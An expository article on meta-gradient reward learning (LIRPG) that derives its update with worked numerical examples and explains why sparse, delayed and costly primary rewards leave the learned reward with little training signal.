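# Why sparse, delayed and costly rewards limit meta-gradient reward learning

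## What is meta-gradient reward learning, and what does it need from the task's own reward?

Meta-gradient reward learning is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Usually a designer writes a fixed rule that produces the reward. Meta-gradient reward learning adds a second reward function with adjustable parameters, and the program trains on that function alone or on the sum of the two. After each round of training, the system computes how a small change in those parameters would have changed the program's results on the designer's reward, then adjusts them in the direction that would have improved those results. This derivative, taken through the training process, is called the meta-gradient.

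The primary reward defines the task, and the designer uses it to judge success. The learned reward is the adjustable one. Papers usually call these the "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" rewards. Designers mostly want a learned reward because training on the primary reward alone goes badly, often because that reward is rare. But the primary reward is also the only training signal for the learned reward. How much this matters depends on the update, which is simple enough to derive in full.

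### Basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on. OpenAI's online primer *Part 1* describes the basic loop, in which the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a reward at each time step. The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, gives a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$ of the environment. The policy's parameters, $\theta$, are usually the weights of a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of chess.

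The return from time step $t$ onwards is a weighted sum of rewards,

$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The agent's aim is a high expected return, $J(\theta)$, which is the average of the return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

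Policy-gradient methods raise $J$ by small steps in $\theta$. They rest on a standard result:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ means the derivatives with respect to each policy parameter, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over episodes. $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. After each episode, the agent makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

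This estimate is noisy because the return also depends on luck and the agent's other actions. Many systems therefore also learn a value function, which predicts the return still to come from a given state, and subtract this prediction from the actual return. An action then becomes more likely only if the return was higher than predicted.

### Why train on anything but the task's reward?

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the reward a designer cares about can be a poor one to give the agent. Their example is a simple simulated animal that lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry. It cannot eat while it is thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

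They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and trained a standard learning algorithm on each function for 75,000 steps. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry but not thirsty (−0.01), although water earns no points. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one also penalised thirst in some way. Scores peaked when the difference between the penalties for these two hungry states was 0.04, and some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agents drank a lot and ate too little.

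Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the general question as an optimisation problem, now known as the optimal reward problem:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from reward function $r$, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $M$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$. The history $h$ records everything that happens while the agent learns in $M$, and $F(h)$ is the designer's score for that history. (Singh and colleagues call $F$ fitness and use "primary reward" differently, for the $r$ built into the agent.) If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the task's own reward, the true optimum does at least as well as that reward by definition, but a practical search may well find something worse.

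The benefit of altering the reward comes from the agent's limitations. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a simulated bird that plans a fixed number of moves ahead while it looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When the worm is beyond the bird's planning depth, a reward for worms alone gives it no reason to prefer one move to another. Adding a bonus for actions it has not taken recently makes it search the corridors systematically. The bonus stopped helping once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, because it could then always plan all the way to a worm.

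In a harder version, the bird could not see the worm until it stood on the same square. When its only reward came from eating worms, it ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than a bird moving at random (0.006). With the best mix of worm reward and recency bonus, it ate 0.0745 worms per step, while a planner that kept track of where the worm might be ate 0.115.

Singh and colleagues looked for a good reward function by exhaustive search. They simulated whole training runs for every candidate and kept the best, which is impractical for a reward function with thousands of parameters. In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced the search with a gradient in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Their agent chose its actions by planning with a model of the environment. Because the planning calculation is differentiable almost everywhere, they could compute how each reward parameter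 affected the agent's behaviour and improve the reward during a single run. Guo and colleagues extended the approach to Atari video games in 2016. In this line of work, the planner stayed fixed and only the reward changed. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents whose policy is also learning. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, then extended the objective from single episodes to an agent's whole training run. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same underlying calculation to a coefficient in the policy's training objective.

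### How LIRPG updates the learned reward

The 2018 method is called LIRPG, short for "learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient". It alternates between an inner loop, which updates the policy to earn more of the learned and primary rewards, and an outer loop, which updates the learned reward so that the policy earns more of the primary reward.

Call the primary reward $r^{ex}$ and the learned reward $r^{in}_\eta(s,a)$, where $\eta$ stands for the learned reward's parameters. The agent plays an episode with policy $\pi_\theta$ and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on the combined reward:

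$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]\,G^{ex+in}_t .$$

The new policy parameters are $\theta'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $G^{ex+in}_t$ is the discounted sum of $r^{ex}+\lambda r^{in}_\eta$ from step $t$ onwards, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the learned reward. (The formula shows the contribution of one time step; every step of the episode adds one like it.)

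Now comes the learned reward's turn. Let $J^{ex}$ be the expected return in primary reward alone. The parameters $\eta$ do not appear in $J^{ex}$ directly. They affect it only because they affected the step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}=\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}}_{\text{first factor}}\ \underbrace{\nabla_\eta\theta'}_{\text{second factor}} .$$

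The first factor measures how much the primary return changes when the new policy changes slightly. The second measures how much the new policy changes when the learned reward changes slightly. Sorg and colleagues had already split their gradient this way for planning agents. Here, a learning step replaces the planning calculation.

To get the second factor, differentiate the policy step with respect to $\eta$. The method treats the old parameters $\theta$ as a constant, and the primary reward does not depend on $\eta$ either, so both drop out. What remains is

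$$\nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\lambda\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r^{in}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Earlier versions of the learned reward helped produce $\theta$, so $\theta$ is not strictly a constant. LIRPG treats it as one and accounts for the learned reward's effect on only a single policy update.

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient for the primary reward, evaluated at the new policy. An honest estimate would need a second episode, played with $\theta'$. To save that episode Zheng and colleagues reuse the first one and correct for the fact that the old policy produced it, a standard device called importance sampling:

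$$\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\approx G^{ex}_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $G^{ex}_t$ is the discounted sum of primary reward from step $t$ onwards. The product of the two factors, times a second step size $\beta$, is the change in $\eta$. Then the cycle starts again with a new episode.

Because the second factor contains $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, this method works only for agents that learn by policy gradient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) starts from a very similar update and derives simpler replacements for its two terms, so that any kind of learner can use the update.

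### One update with numbers

Suppose each episode is a single choice between two buttons. Button A gives a primary reward of 1 and button B gives 0. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and presses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $\theta=0$, so both buttons have probability 0.5. The learned reward has two parameters, $\eta_A$ for pressing A and $\eta_B$ for pressing B. LIRPG starts them at random values, say $\eta_A=0$ and $\eta_B=0.5$, which favor the wrong button. Let $\alpha=0.4$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$.

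If the agent presses A, the combined return is $1+0=1$. For this policy, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A)$ is one minus the probability of A, which is 0.5. The policy step gives $\theta'=0+0.4\times1\times0.5=0.2$, which raises the probability of A to about 0.55.

For the learned reward, the second factor is $0.4\times1\times0.5=0.2$, so one more unit of $\eta_A$ would have raised $\theta'$ by another 0.2. The first factor is the primary return, 1, times the slope of the new probability of A, $0.55\times0.45\approx0.2475$, divided by the old probability, 0.5, which gives 0.495. The product of the two factors is 0.099, so $\eta_A$ rises from 0 to 0.099. The next press of A will give the agent a reward of 1.099 instead of 1, and the policy will move towards A a little faster than under the primary reward alone.

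If the agent instead presses B from the same starting point, the combined return is $0+0.5$, all of it from the badly set learned reward. The gradient term for B is −0.5, so $\theta'=0.4\times0.5\times(-0.5)=-0.1$, and the probability of A falls to 0.475. The learned reward has made the policy worse. The second factor is −0.2, which correctly reflects that a higher $\eta_B$ pushes the policy away from A. But the first factor is a multiple of the primary return, which is 0, so the product is 0 and $\eta_B$ stays at 0.5.

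### What the primary reward has to supply

The second factor does not include the primary reward. It measures how strongly the learned reward affects the policy, and it is just as large when the effect is harmful. The system can therefore learn which policy changes are good only through the first factor.

The agent can learn from the failed episode in two ways, and both need primary reward from other episodes. It can play the second episode after all. If it pressed A in that episode, the first factor would be about 0.525, and $\eta_B$ would fall by 0.105, which is the right direction. It can also use a value function for the primary reward, as Zheng and colleagues do in their full system. If the value function predicts a return of 0.5, the failed episode scores −0.5 instead of 0, and $\eta_B$ falls by about 0.05. But an accurate prediction of 0.5 requires earlier episodes in which pressing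 A produced primary reward. If the agent has only ever seen zero primary reward, the value function can only learn to predict zero.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in closed boxes, but only during the second half of each agent's 20,000-step life. They searched exhaustively through 54,000 candidate reward functions, and the best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes. Agents trained on it spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, so they were ready to eat the food as soon as it appeared. A reward function can therefore be very useful during a long stretch with no primary reward. The search could find this one because it scored complete lives, including the half with food. If LIRPG had started from scratch in the same world, the task's reward of zero would have made its updates to the reward function zero for the first 10,000 steps.

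The main tests of LIRPG do not examine this weakness. Zheng and colleagues added the method to A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, on 15 Atari games, with changes in the game score as the primary reward. The version with a learned reward did better than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than ten per cent on 9. It also beat A2C with a small constant bonus for staying alive on 13 of the 15.

Two features of the set-up limit what these results show. For each game, the authors tried up to 24 combinations of two settings that only their method has and plotted the best, while plain A2C ran on its default settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning. They also picked games on which A2C already performed well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. On such games the score changes often, so the first factor is seldom uninformative for long. The experiments are decent evidence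 that a learned reward can speed up an agent that is already succeeding, but they don't show whether it can help one that isn't.

### Sparse, delayed and costly rewards

A primary reward can be sparse, delayed or costly. Each of these problems affects the formula at a different point, though they are easily confused. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient reinforcement learning, while costly rewards get less attention.

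A reward is sparse if it is the same, usually zero, in almost all the episodes the current policy produces. Guessing the code of a three-digit bicycle lock is like this. Each try takes a second and the answer comes at once, but 999 codes out of 1,000 give the same answer. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a formal version, which it takes from Arumugam and colleagues. A task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

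$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_\pi(Z\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P_\pi(Z\mid s)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

$Z$ is the return, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Even under the policy for which actions matter most, knowing the agent's action changes the forecast of its return by no more than $\varepsilon$ on average. Because this definition takes the maximum over all policies, it makes sparsity a property of the task. A meta-gradient, however, depends on how sparse the reward is under the current policy. A video game may give points often to a competent player but rarely to an agent that is just starting to learn.

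A delayed reward arrives long after the actions, or the policy updates, that caused it. In an old house, the shower may respond half a minute after someone turns the tap. Every turn has an effect, so the feedback isn't sparse, but the person may turn the tap three more times before the water runs hot. The survey separates two reasons for delay. Sometimes an early action leads to reward only if the right later actions follow, as when an agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. In other cases the outcome is already settled but shows up late, and the agent has to disregard everything it did in between. LIRPG has a further limit because its second factor covers only a single policy update. If a change in the learned reward helps only many updates later, the calculation misses it.

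The same survey notes that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. The LIRPG paper is an example. It describes simulated-robot tasks as sparse when the experimenters had only delayed the reward, withholding it and then giving it as a sum every 10, 20 or 40 steps.

A costly reward is one that the designer can measure only a limited number of times, because each measurement takes money, labour or calendar time. Cutting open a melon, for example, shows immediately whether it is ripe, but uses up the melon. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) models this cost as a fixed price $c>0$ that the agent pays each time it chooses to observe its reward. The agent tries to maximise total reward minus total payments. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial in which the rewards are patients' outcomes, measured by expensive medical tests. The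 model assumes that a reward arrives without delay once the agent has paid for it, so cost is kept separate from delay. LIRPG includes no such price and uses the primary reward at every step. Each run in the Atari experiments lasted 50 million steps. An emulator can supply that many scores for the price of the electricity, but a hospital could not measure that many patient outcomes.

A task can have any combination of these conditions. When a computer plays chess against itself, the reward is delayed but neither sparse nor costly. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease has all three conditions, because nearly all the volunteers stay healthy with or without the vaccine, the result takes years, and each volunteer costs money. Combinations can be worse than the separate conditions, because the natural response to a sparse reward is to run more episodes, which a costly reward rules out.

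## Why does a rare reward leave the learned reward with so little to learn from?

Only the first factor of the meta-gradient depends on the primary reward. To estimate it, the agent in practice plays a batch of $n$ episodes and averages over them. Write $G_k$ for the primary return of episode $k$, and $u_k$ for the direction in parameter space that makes that episode's actions more likely. The estimated meta-gradient is then roughly

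$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}G_k\,u_k\Big)\;\nabla_\eta\theta' .$$

If no episode in the batch earned any primary reward, every $G_k$ is 0, so the bracket is 0 and $\eta$ doesn't change. The correction for reusing old episodes changes $u_k$ slightly but doesn't affect the argument.

### Ten choices in a row

Suppose an episode consists of ten two-way choices, and the primary reward is 1 if all ten are right and 0 otherwise. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-10}$, or once in 1,024 episodes. A batch of 100 episodes contains at least one success with probability

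$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{1024}\Big)^{100}\approx 0.093 .$$

About 91% of batches leave the learned reward unchanged, and it takes about eleven batches on average to get the first useful one. With twenty choices, the chance that a batch contains a success falls to about 0.01%, and the average wait rises to roughly 10,500 batches, or more than a million episodes.

Engineers run into this problem with or without a learned reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter language model to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. The model tried each bug several times and learned from differences in reward between the attempts. In nearly every group of attempts, all of them failed, so those groups gave the model no differences to learn from. Stabilising the run stopped the model from getting worse, but at the end only about 5% of attempts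 passed any test, and the model had not learned to fix any new bugs.

### What a baseline or a value function changes

Most systems subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average return, from each return, so a failed episode has weight $-b$ instead of 0. This makes the update nonzero but adds almost no information. The directions $u_k$ average to zero over all the episodes a policy might produce, so a constant baseline cancels out. In a finite batch it does not cancel exactly, and the remainder pushes the policy away from whatever actions happened to come up most often. Each failure does rule out one of the 1,024 sequences, but with the average return as the baseline, it has about a thousandth of the weight of a success, roughly in proportion to the information it provides.

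Some algorithms, including GRPO, a popular method for training language models, use the batch's own average reward as the baseline. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give each answer's weight in GRPO as its reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by a measure of spread. If every answer to a question is wrong, the rewards and their average are all 0, so every weight is 0.

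LIRPG also uses the same episodes for both factors, which biases its updates to the learned reward. In the two-button example, if neither button gives any reward but the value function wrongly predicts a return of 0.5, pressing A lowers $\eta_A$ by about 0.05, and pressing B lowers $\eta_B$ by the same amount. The learned reward falls for whichever button the agent presses, although the buttons are equally good. More updates won't average this bias away, though larger batches shrink it.

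A value function can introduce bias in another way. Many systems score an action by $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the value function's prediction, instead of waiting for the full return. While every reward is zero, this score depends only on $V$. An untrained network makes arbitrary predictions, so an action scores well if it happens to lead to a state with a high prediction. As training continues with only zero rewards, the predictions approach zero and the update disappears again.

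Zheng and colleagues trained their reward networks with RMSProp on Atari and Adam on simulated robots. Both optimisers divide a gradient by its typical recent size. Rescaling of this kind is necessary in LIRPG because its second factor contains $\alpha\lambda$, which on Atari was at most $0.0007\times0.05=0.000035$. But it can also turn a tiny amount of leftover noise into an update of ordinary size.

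Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more sophisticated training methods help when a model never succeeds. They asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and it never found one. One method, VinePPO, estimates the value of each intermediate step by letting the model continue from there several times. No continuation succeeded, so every estimate was zero. Another method trains the model to get at least one of $N$ attempts right, and it gives failures a large negative weight when success is rare. On a smaller graph, this made the model repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for differing from the original model prevented the repetition, but the model still learned nothing. Both methods worked on an easy graph that the model could already solve about 20%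 of the time. On the hard graph, the model learned only when suitable easier graphs were added to its training data.

### One success is not enough

A batch with a success in it gives a non-zero update, but a very inaccurate one. If the true success rate is $p$, an estimate from $n$ episodes has a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} .$$

With 100 episodes, the relative error of the estimated success rate is 10% when the true rate is one half and about 320% when it is 1 in 1,024. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 102,000 episodes at the lower rate, and about 105 million for the twenty-choice task. If the policy has one parameter per choice and the system uses raw returns, each component of the policy gradient has the same relative error as the success rate. At a success rate of 1 in 1,024, most batches of 100 episodes give a gradient estimate of exactly zero, and a batch with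 one success gives an estimate about ten times too high.

The second factor has its own noise. When two independent estimates have relative errors $a$ and $b$, their product has a relative error of

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+a^2b^2},$$

and the last term means that each error magnifies the other. Suppose the learned reward pays $\eta$ for the right choice at step ten, with no discounting. Its estimated effect on the policy, added up over the ten policy parameters, has a relative error of about 44% with 100 episodes. Most of that comes from the nine earlier choices, which the update also credits with the payment although they had no influence on it. Combined with the 320% in the first factor, the total is about 350%. If the second factor's error were 100%, the total would be about 460%. So the rarity of success does most of the damage in this example, and a badly estimated second factor adds to it.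 These figures assume a fresh batch for each factor. LIRPG's reuse of episodes makes the two errors dependent, which is where the bias in the two-button example came from.

### The learned reward needs what it is supposed to provide

Designers want a learned reward because success is rare, but the meta-gradient needs successes to train it. Once successes are common, the policy can learn from the primary reward directly. In the ten-choice task, an agent that gets each choice right 70% of the time succeeds in 2.8% of episodes, but 94% of its batches contain a success, and an ordinary policy gradient is already working by then.

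A learned reward may still be useful when the agent succeeds often enough to train it but learns slowly without it. LIRPG's gains on Atari came from games of roughly this kind.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, the rewards were summed and delayed, but the sums still varied with how well the robot was moving, so almost any batch could show that some actions were better than others. With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG beat PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on four of the five robots and did worse on the fifth. On three of the five, training on the learned reward alone worked about as well as training on both rewards. These results don't show that LIRPG would do as well with a rare reward.

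*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward varies little across a language model's outputs, the model learns slowly from it, however accurate the reward is. A reward that works well for one model can therefore work badly for another, which is a good reason to fit the reward to the learner. Ideally, a learned reward would vary where the primary reward doesn't. But the meta-gradient that trains the learned reward is computed from the primary reward, so it provides little signal when the primary reward varies little.

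### Do ordinary policy gradients starve in the same way?

Little of this is specific to reward learning. The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient, so an agent without a learned reward would be stuck too. Much of the relevant theory is about ordinary policy gradients.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of $H+2$ states with a single reward at the far end. If the policy takes the right action with probability below one quarter in every state, then for long enough chains the gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H=600$ this bound is below $10^{-71}$, although the policy is far from optimal. The bound applies to the exact gradient, and an agent that estimated the gradient from sampled episodes would almost certainly get zero.

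According to the same analysis, older algorithms that explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. The difficulty therefore comes from following the gradient of the return, as meta-gradient reward learning does, rather than from the task itself.

A bound in Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, makes the link to rarity explicit. If the chance of a positive reward at a time step is at most $\varepsilon$ under every policy, then

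$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\,R_{\max}\,\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\kappa$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is at most this bound times the size of the second factor. A tenfold drop in $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers the ceiling on both gradients tenfold.

Starting the agent in more varied places doesn't always help. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) describes a chain-like task, with at most three actions per state, where the basic method needs exponentially many steps even though training starts equally often from every state.

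Nor does it help much to give successes more weight. Davis and Recht show that several popular methods for training language models on right-or-wrong rewards all climb some increasing function $h(p)$ of the success probability. For the basic policy gradient, $h(p)=p$. For GRPO it is close to the arcsine of $\sqrt p$, and for a method that trains only on correct answers it is close to $\log p$. The logarithm looks like a cure, because its gradient is $\nabla p/p$, and dividing by $p=1/1024$ magnifies the signal 1,024 times. With batches of 100, however, their formula gives a magnification of

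$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{100}}{p}\approx 95,$$

which is just 1,024 times the 9.3% chance that a batch contains a success. The other 91% of batches still contribute nothing.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. If the starting model gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of reward measurements training needs grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Under their assumptions, no choice of baseline or value function improves on that rate.

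In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models only for producing one particular film quotation word for word. A model that started with a 3.52% success rate showed no visible progress for about 40 training steps, then reached 99.9%. A model that started at 0.48% got to 10%, one that started at 0.31% got to 0.71%, and one that started at 0% stayed there. These figures do not give a universal threshold, since another model started at 3.92% on a competition mathematics problem and reached only 10.2%.

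### An untrained reward still moves the policy

Reward learning adds a problem that an ordinary policy gradient doesn't have. When an ordinary agent uses raw returns and sees only zeros, its policy doesn't change. In the ten-choice task, it keeps choosing at random and succeeds after about 1,024 episodes on average. An agent with a learned reward trains on that reward from the start, while the reward's values are still arbitrary. Even if the learned reward has a small weight, it is the only nonzero reward the agent receives until it first succeeds.

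Suppose the untrained reward favours one option at random in each of the ten choices, and training on it raises the probability of every favoured option from 0.5 to 0.8. If the favoured option is right all ten times, the success rate rises to about 1 in 9. If it is right five times, the most likely number, the rate drops to about 1 in 9,500. The success rate rises only if at least seven of the ten are right, which happens for about 17% of random rewards.

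The average success rate over all random rewards is still exactly 1 in 1,024. But if the policy stays where the random reward has put it, the average wait for a success rises from 1,024 episodes to about 89,000, because the unlucky agents wait so long. Real agents often have some protection against this. For instance, A2C includes a term that rewards the policy for staying random, which limits how far it can drift.

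Cho and Tran came closest to testing this directly. Their algorithm, IRPO, trains several copies of a policy, each on its own fixed intrinsic reward, and then measures how much primary reward the copies earn. Like LIRPG, it uses the chain rule to carry that result back through the copies' updates, but it adjusts the starting policy instead of the rewards. The intrinsic rewards normally encourage the agent to spread out through its environment. When Cho and Tran replaced them with the outputs of an untrained neural network, results got worse in one maze and were about as good on average but more variable in another. Arbitrary rewards can evidently help an agent explore, at least when several copies try different ones. LIRPG has only one learned reward and one policy, so it has no other copies to rely on if that reward leads to poor exploration.

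Clay and colleagues also trained language models with random numbers as rewards. A Qwen model trained on a narrow set of mathematics questions got better at mathematics, but an OLMo model trained on 100 mathematics questions fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics. They attribute this to random rewards reinforcing whatever a model already tends to do, which helps if those tendencies are good. Their rewards were new random numbers each time, whereas an untrained reward network gives the same situation the same value every time. The network therefore pushes the policy more consistently and could well move it further.

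The drift can continue even while the agent's total reward is rising. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with a single question, where the starting policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. Under the basic policy gradient, the expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. This "coverage collapse" happens even with exact gradients, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not prevent it. The proof covers a single fixed reward, but adding an arbitrary learned reward to a rare primary one can easily cause the same problem, because the policy can collect more learned reward while its chance of real success shrinks.

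### Why a success rate near 100% is uninformative too

A right-or-wrong reward with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If an agent fails once in 1,024 episodes on average, 91% of its 100-episode batches contain no failures. If the system subtracts the batch average, every episode in such a batch gets a weight of zero, as it would in a batch where every episode fails.

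With raw returns, the update is nonzero but no more useful. If both buttons in the two-button example give a reward of 1, pressing either one raises its learned reward by about 0.1, so the agent gets no information about which action is better.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For any one input to a language model, the length of the policy gradient is at most a constant times

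$$\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward}\big)^{2/3},$$

where the constant depends on the model and the length of its output. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound at all. It makes no difference whether the outputs are all terrible, all mediocre or all excellent, as long as they earn nearly the same reward.

Razin and colleagues found many inputs of this kind, with average rewards well below the maximum, in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. Training on correct examples first solved the problem, while higher learning rates and more random outputs did not. On some datasets, correct examples for 1% of the inputs were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with examples for all of them.

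Once an agent nearly always succeeds, the meta-gradient can no longer correct flaws in the learned reward that don't affect that agent. This hardly matters for the agent's results on its current task, where there is little left to gain. It matters more to anyone who wants to reuse the learned reward, because the same flaws might affect a new agent trained on it. The most informative tasks are those where success is neither rare nor nearly certain. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for picking an agent's practice goals, got the best results with goals that the agent reached about half the time.

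### Which kinds of structure make a rare reward learnable?

Some tasks with rare rewards have structure that a learner can exploit. In *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) write the reward as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. They assume that the table is approximately low-rank (a few underlying patterns explain most of its entries), apart from a few isolated spikes and some noise. A learner can then fill in entries it has never seen. A table with 1,000 states and 100 actions has 100,000 entries, but if five patterns explain it, the number of unknowns is on the order of $5\times(1000+100)=5{,}500$.

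This helps less with rare success than the title suggests. The paper's lower bound, which measures how hard the problem is without structure, concerns rewards that the agent seldom observes. In the ten-choice task, the agent observes its reward every time, but the reward is nearly always zero. The recovery guarantee also covers only the low-rank part of the table. A single reward at the end of a long sequence is one of the isolated spikes, and a learner could not predict it from the other entries.

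Rewarding each step of a task looks more promising. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, a learner rewarded only for the complete answer can need a number of measurements that grows like $k^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps and $k$ is the number of options at each step. If the learner can check after each step whether the answer is right so far, the growth is more like $kN$. For ten steps with two options each, that is 20 measurements instead of 1,024, ignoring constants.

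Clay and colleagues saw a gain of this kind. On the mathematics problem where training had stalled at 10.2%, partial credit for five intermediate results raised the same model to 92.2%. For the film quotation, a reward based on the number of single-character edits between the output and the target raised the model from 10%, where it had stalled, to nearly 50%. Partial credit had limits, though. A model that they had deliberately trained away from the right answer to the mathematics problem earned more and more partial credit but never solved it. In both tasks, the people who designed the partial credit already knew the answer.

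## What goes wrong when the reward arrives late?

The harm from a late reward depends on how late it is. When the delay falls within one episode, many actions separate the cause from the outcome, and the meta-gradient becomes small or noisy. A delay of many episodes is harder to handle because the policy changes in the meantime, and a gradient that covers only the first few changes can point in the wrong direction. If the outcome arrives after training has ended, the system has nothing to compute a gradient from.

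### Delay within an episode

Suppose an agent's first action earns a reward of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, this reward adds only

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

to the return from the first step. The policy update uses this return, and so does the first factor of the meta-gradient. The learned reward therefore gets almost no information about whether it was right to encourage the action. At this discount factor, a reward of 0.01 after 20 steps outweighs a reward of 100 after 1,000 steps. Rescaling the gradient doesn't help, because it enlarges the influence of both rewards equally.

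A discount factor of 0.9999 would preserve about 90% of the late reward, but then every action in the episode gets credit for it. Suppose an episode consists of 1,000 two-way choices, and only the first affects the reward. The policy has one parameter per choice, starts out choosing at random, and learns from the undiscounted returns of 100 episodes. The gradient for the first choice averages 0.25. The gradients for the other 999 choices average zero, but in any one batch they add noise with a typical length of about 1.12, more than four times the first choice's average gradient. With ten choices per episode instead of 1,000, this noise would be about 0.11. To keep the noise constant, the policy needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of irrelevant actions.

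A learned reward could pay for the first action immediately, but the system would have to find it by following the same noisy gradient. (Some methods instead divide the late outcome into earlier payments.)

### How LIRPG did with delayed rewards

Zheng and colleagues created this kind of delay by withholding rewards for 10, 20 or 40 steps from five simulated robots in the MuJoCo benchmark (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid). They trained each agent for one million steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

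When rewards were delayed by 20 steps, LIRPG did worse than plain PPO only on Ant. Compared with PPO plus a constant bonus for staying alive, LIRPG did better on four robots and about equally well on HalfCheetah. This comparison favoured the bonus because the experimenters tuned its size for each robot but used the same LIRPG settings throughout. Training the policy on the learned reward alone gave worse results on Hopper, and better results on HalfCheetah, than training it on the learned and task rewards together. The paper's discussion covers only the 20-step delay, and the curves for delays of 10 and 40 steps are in an appendix.

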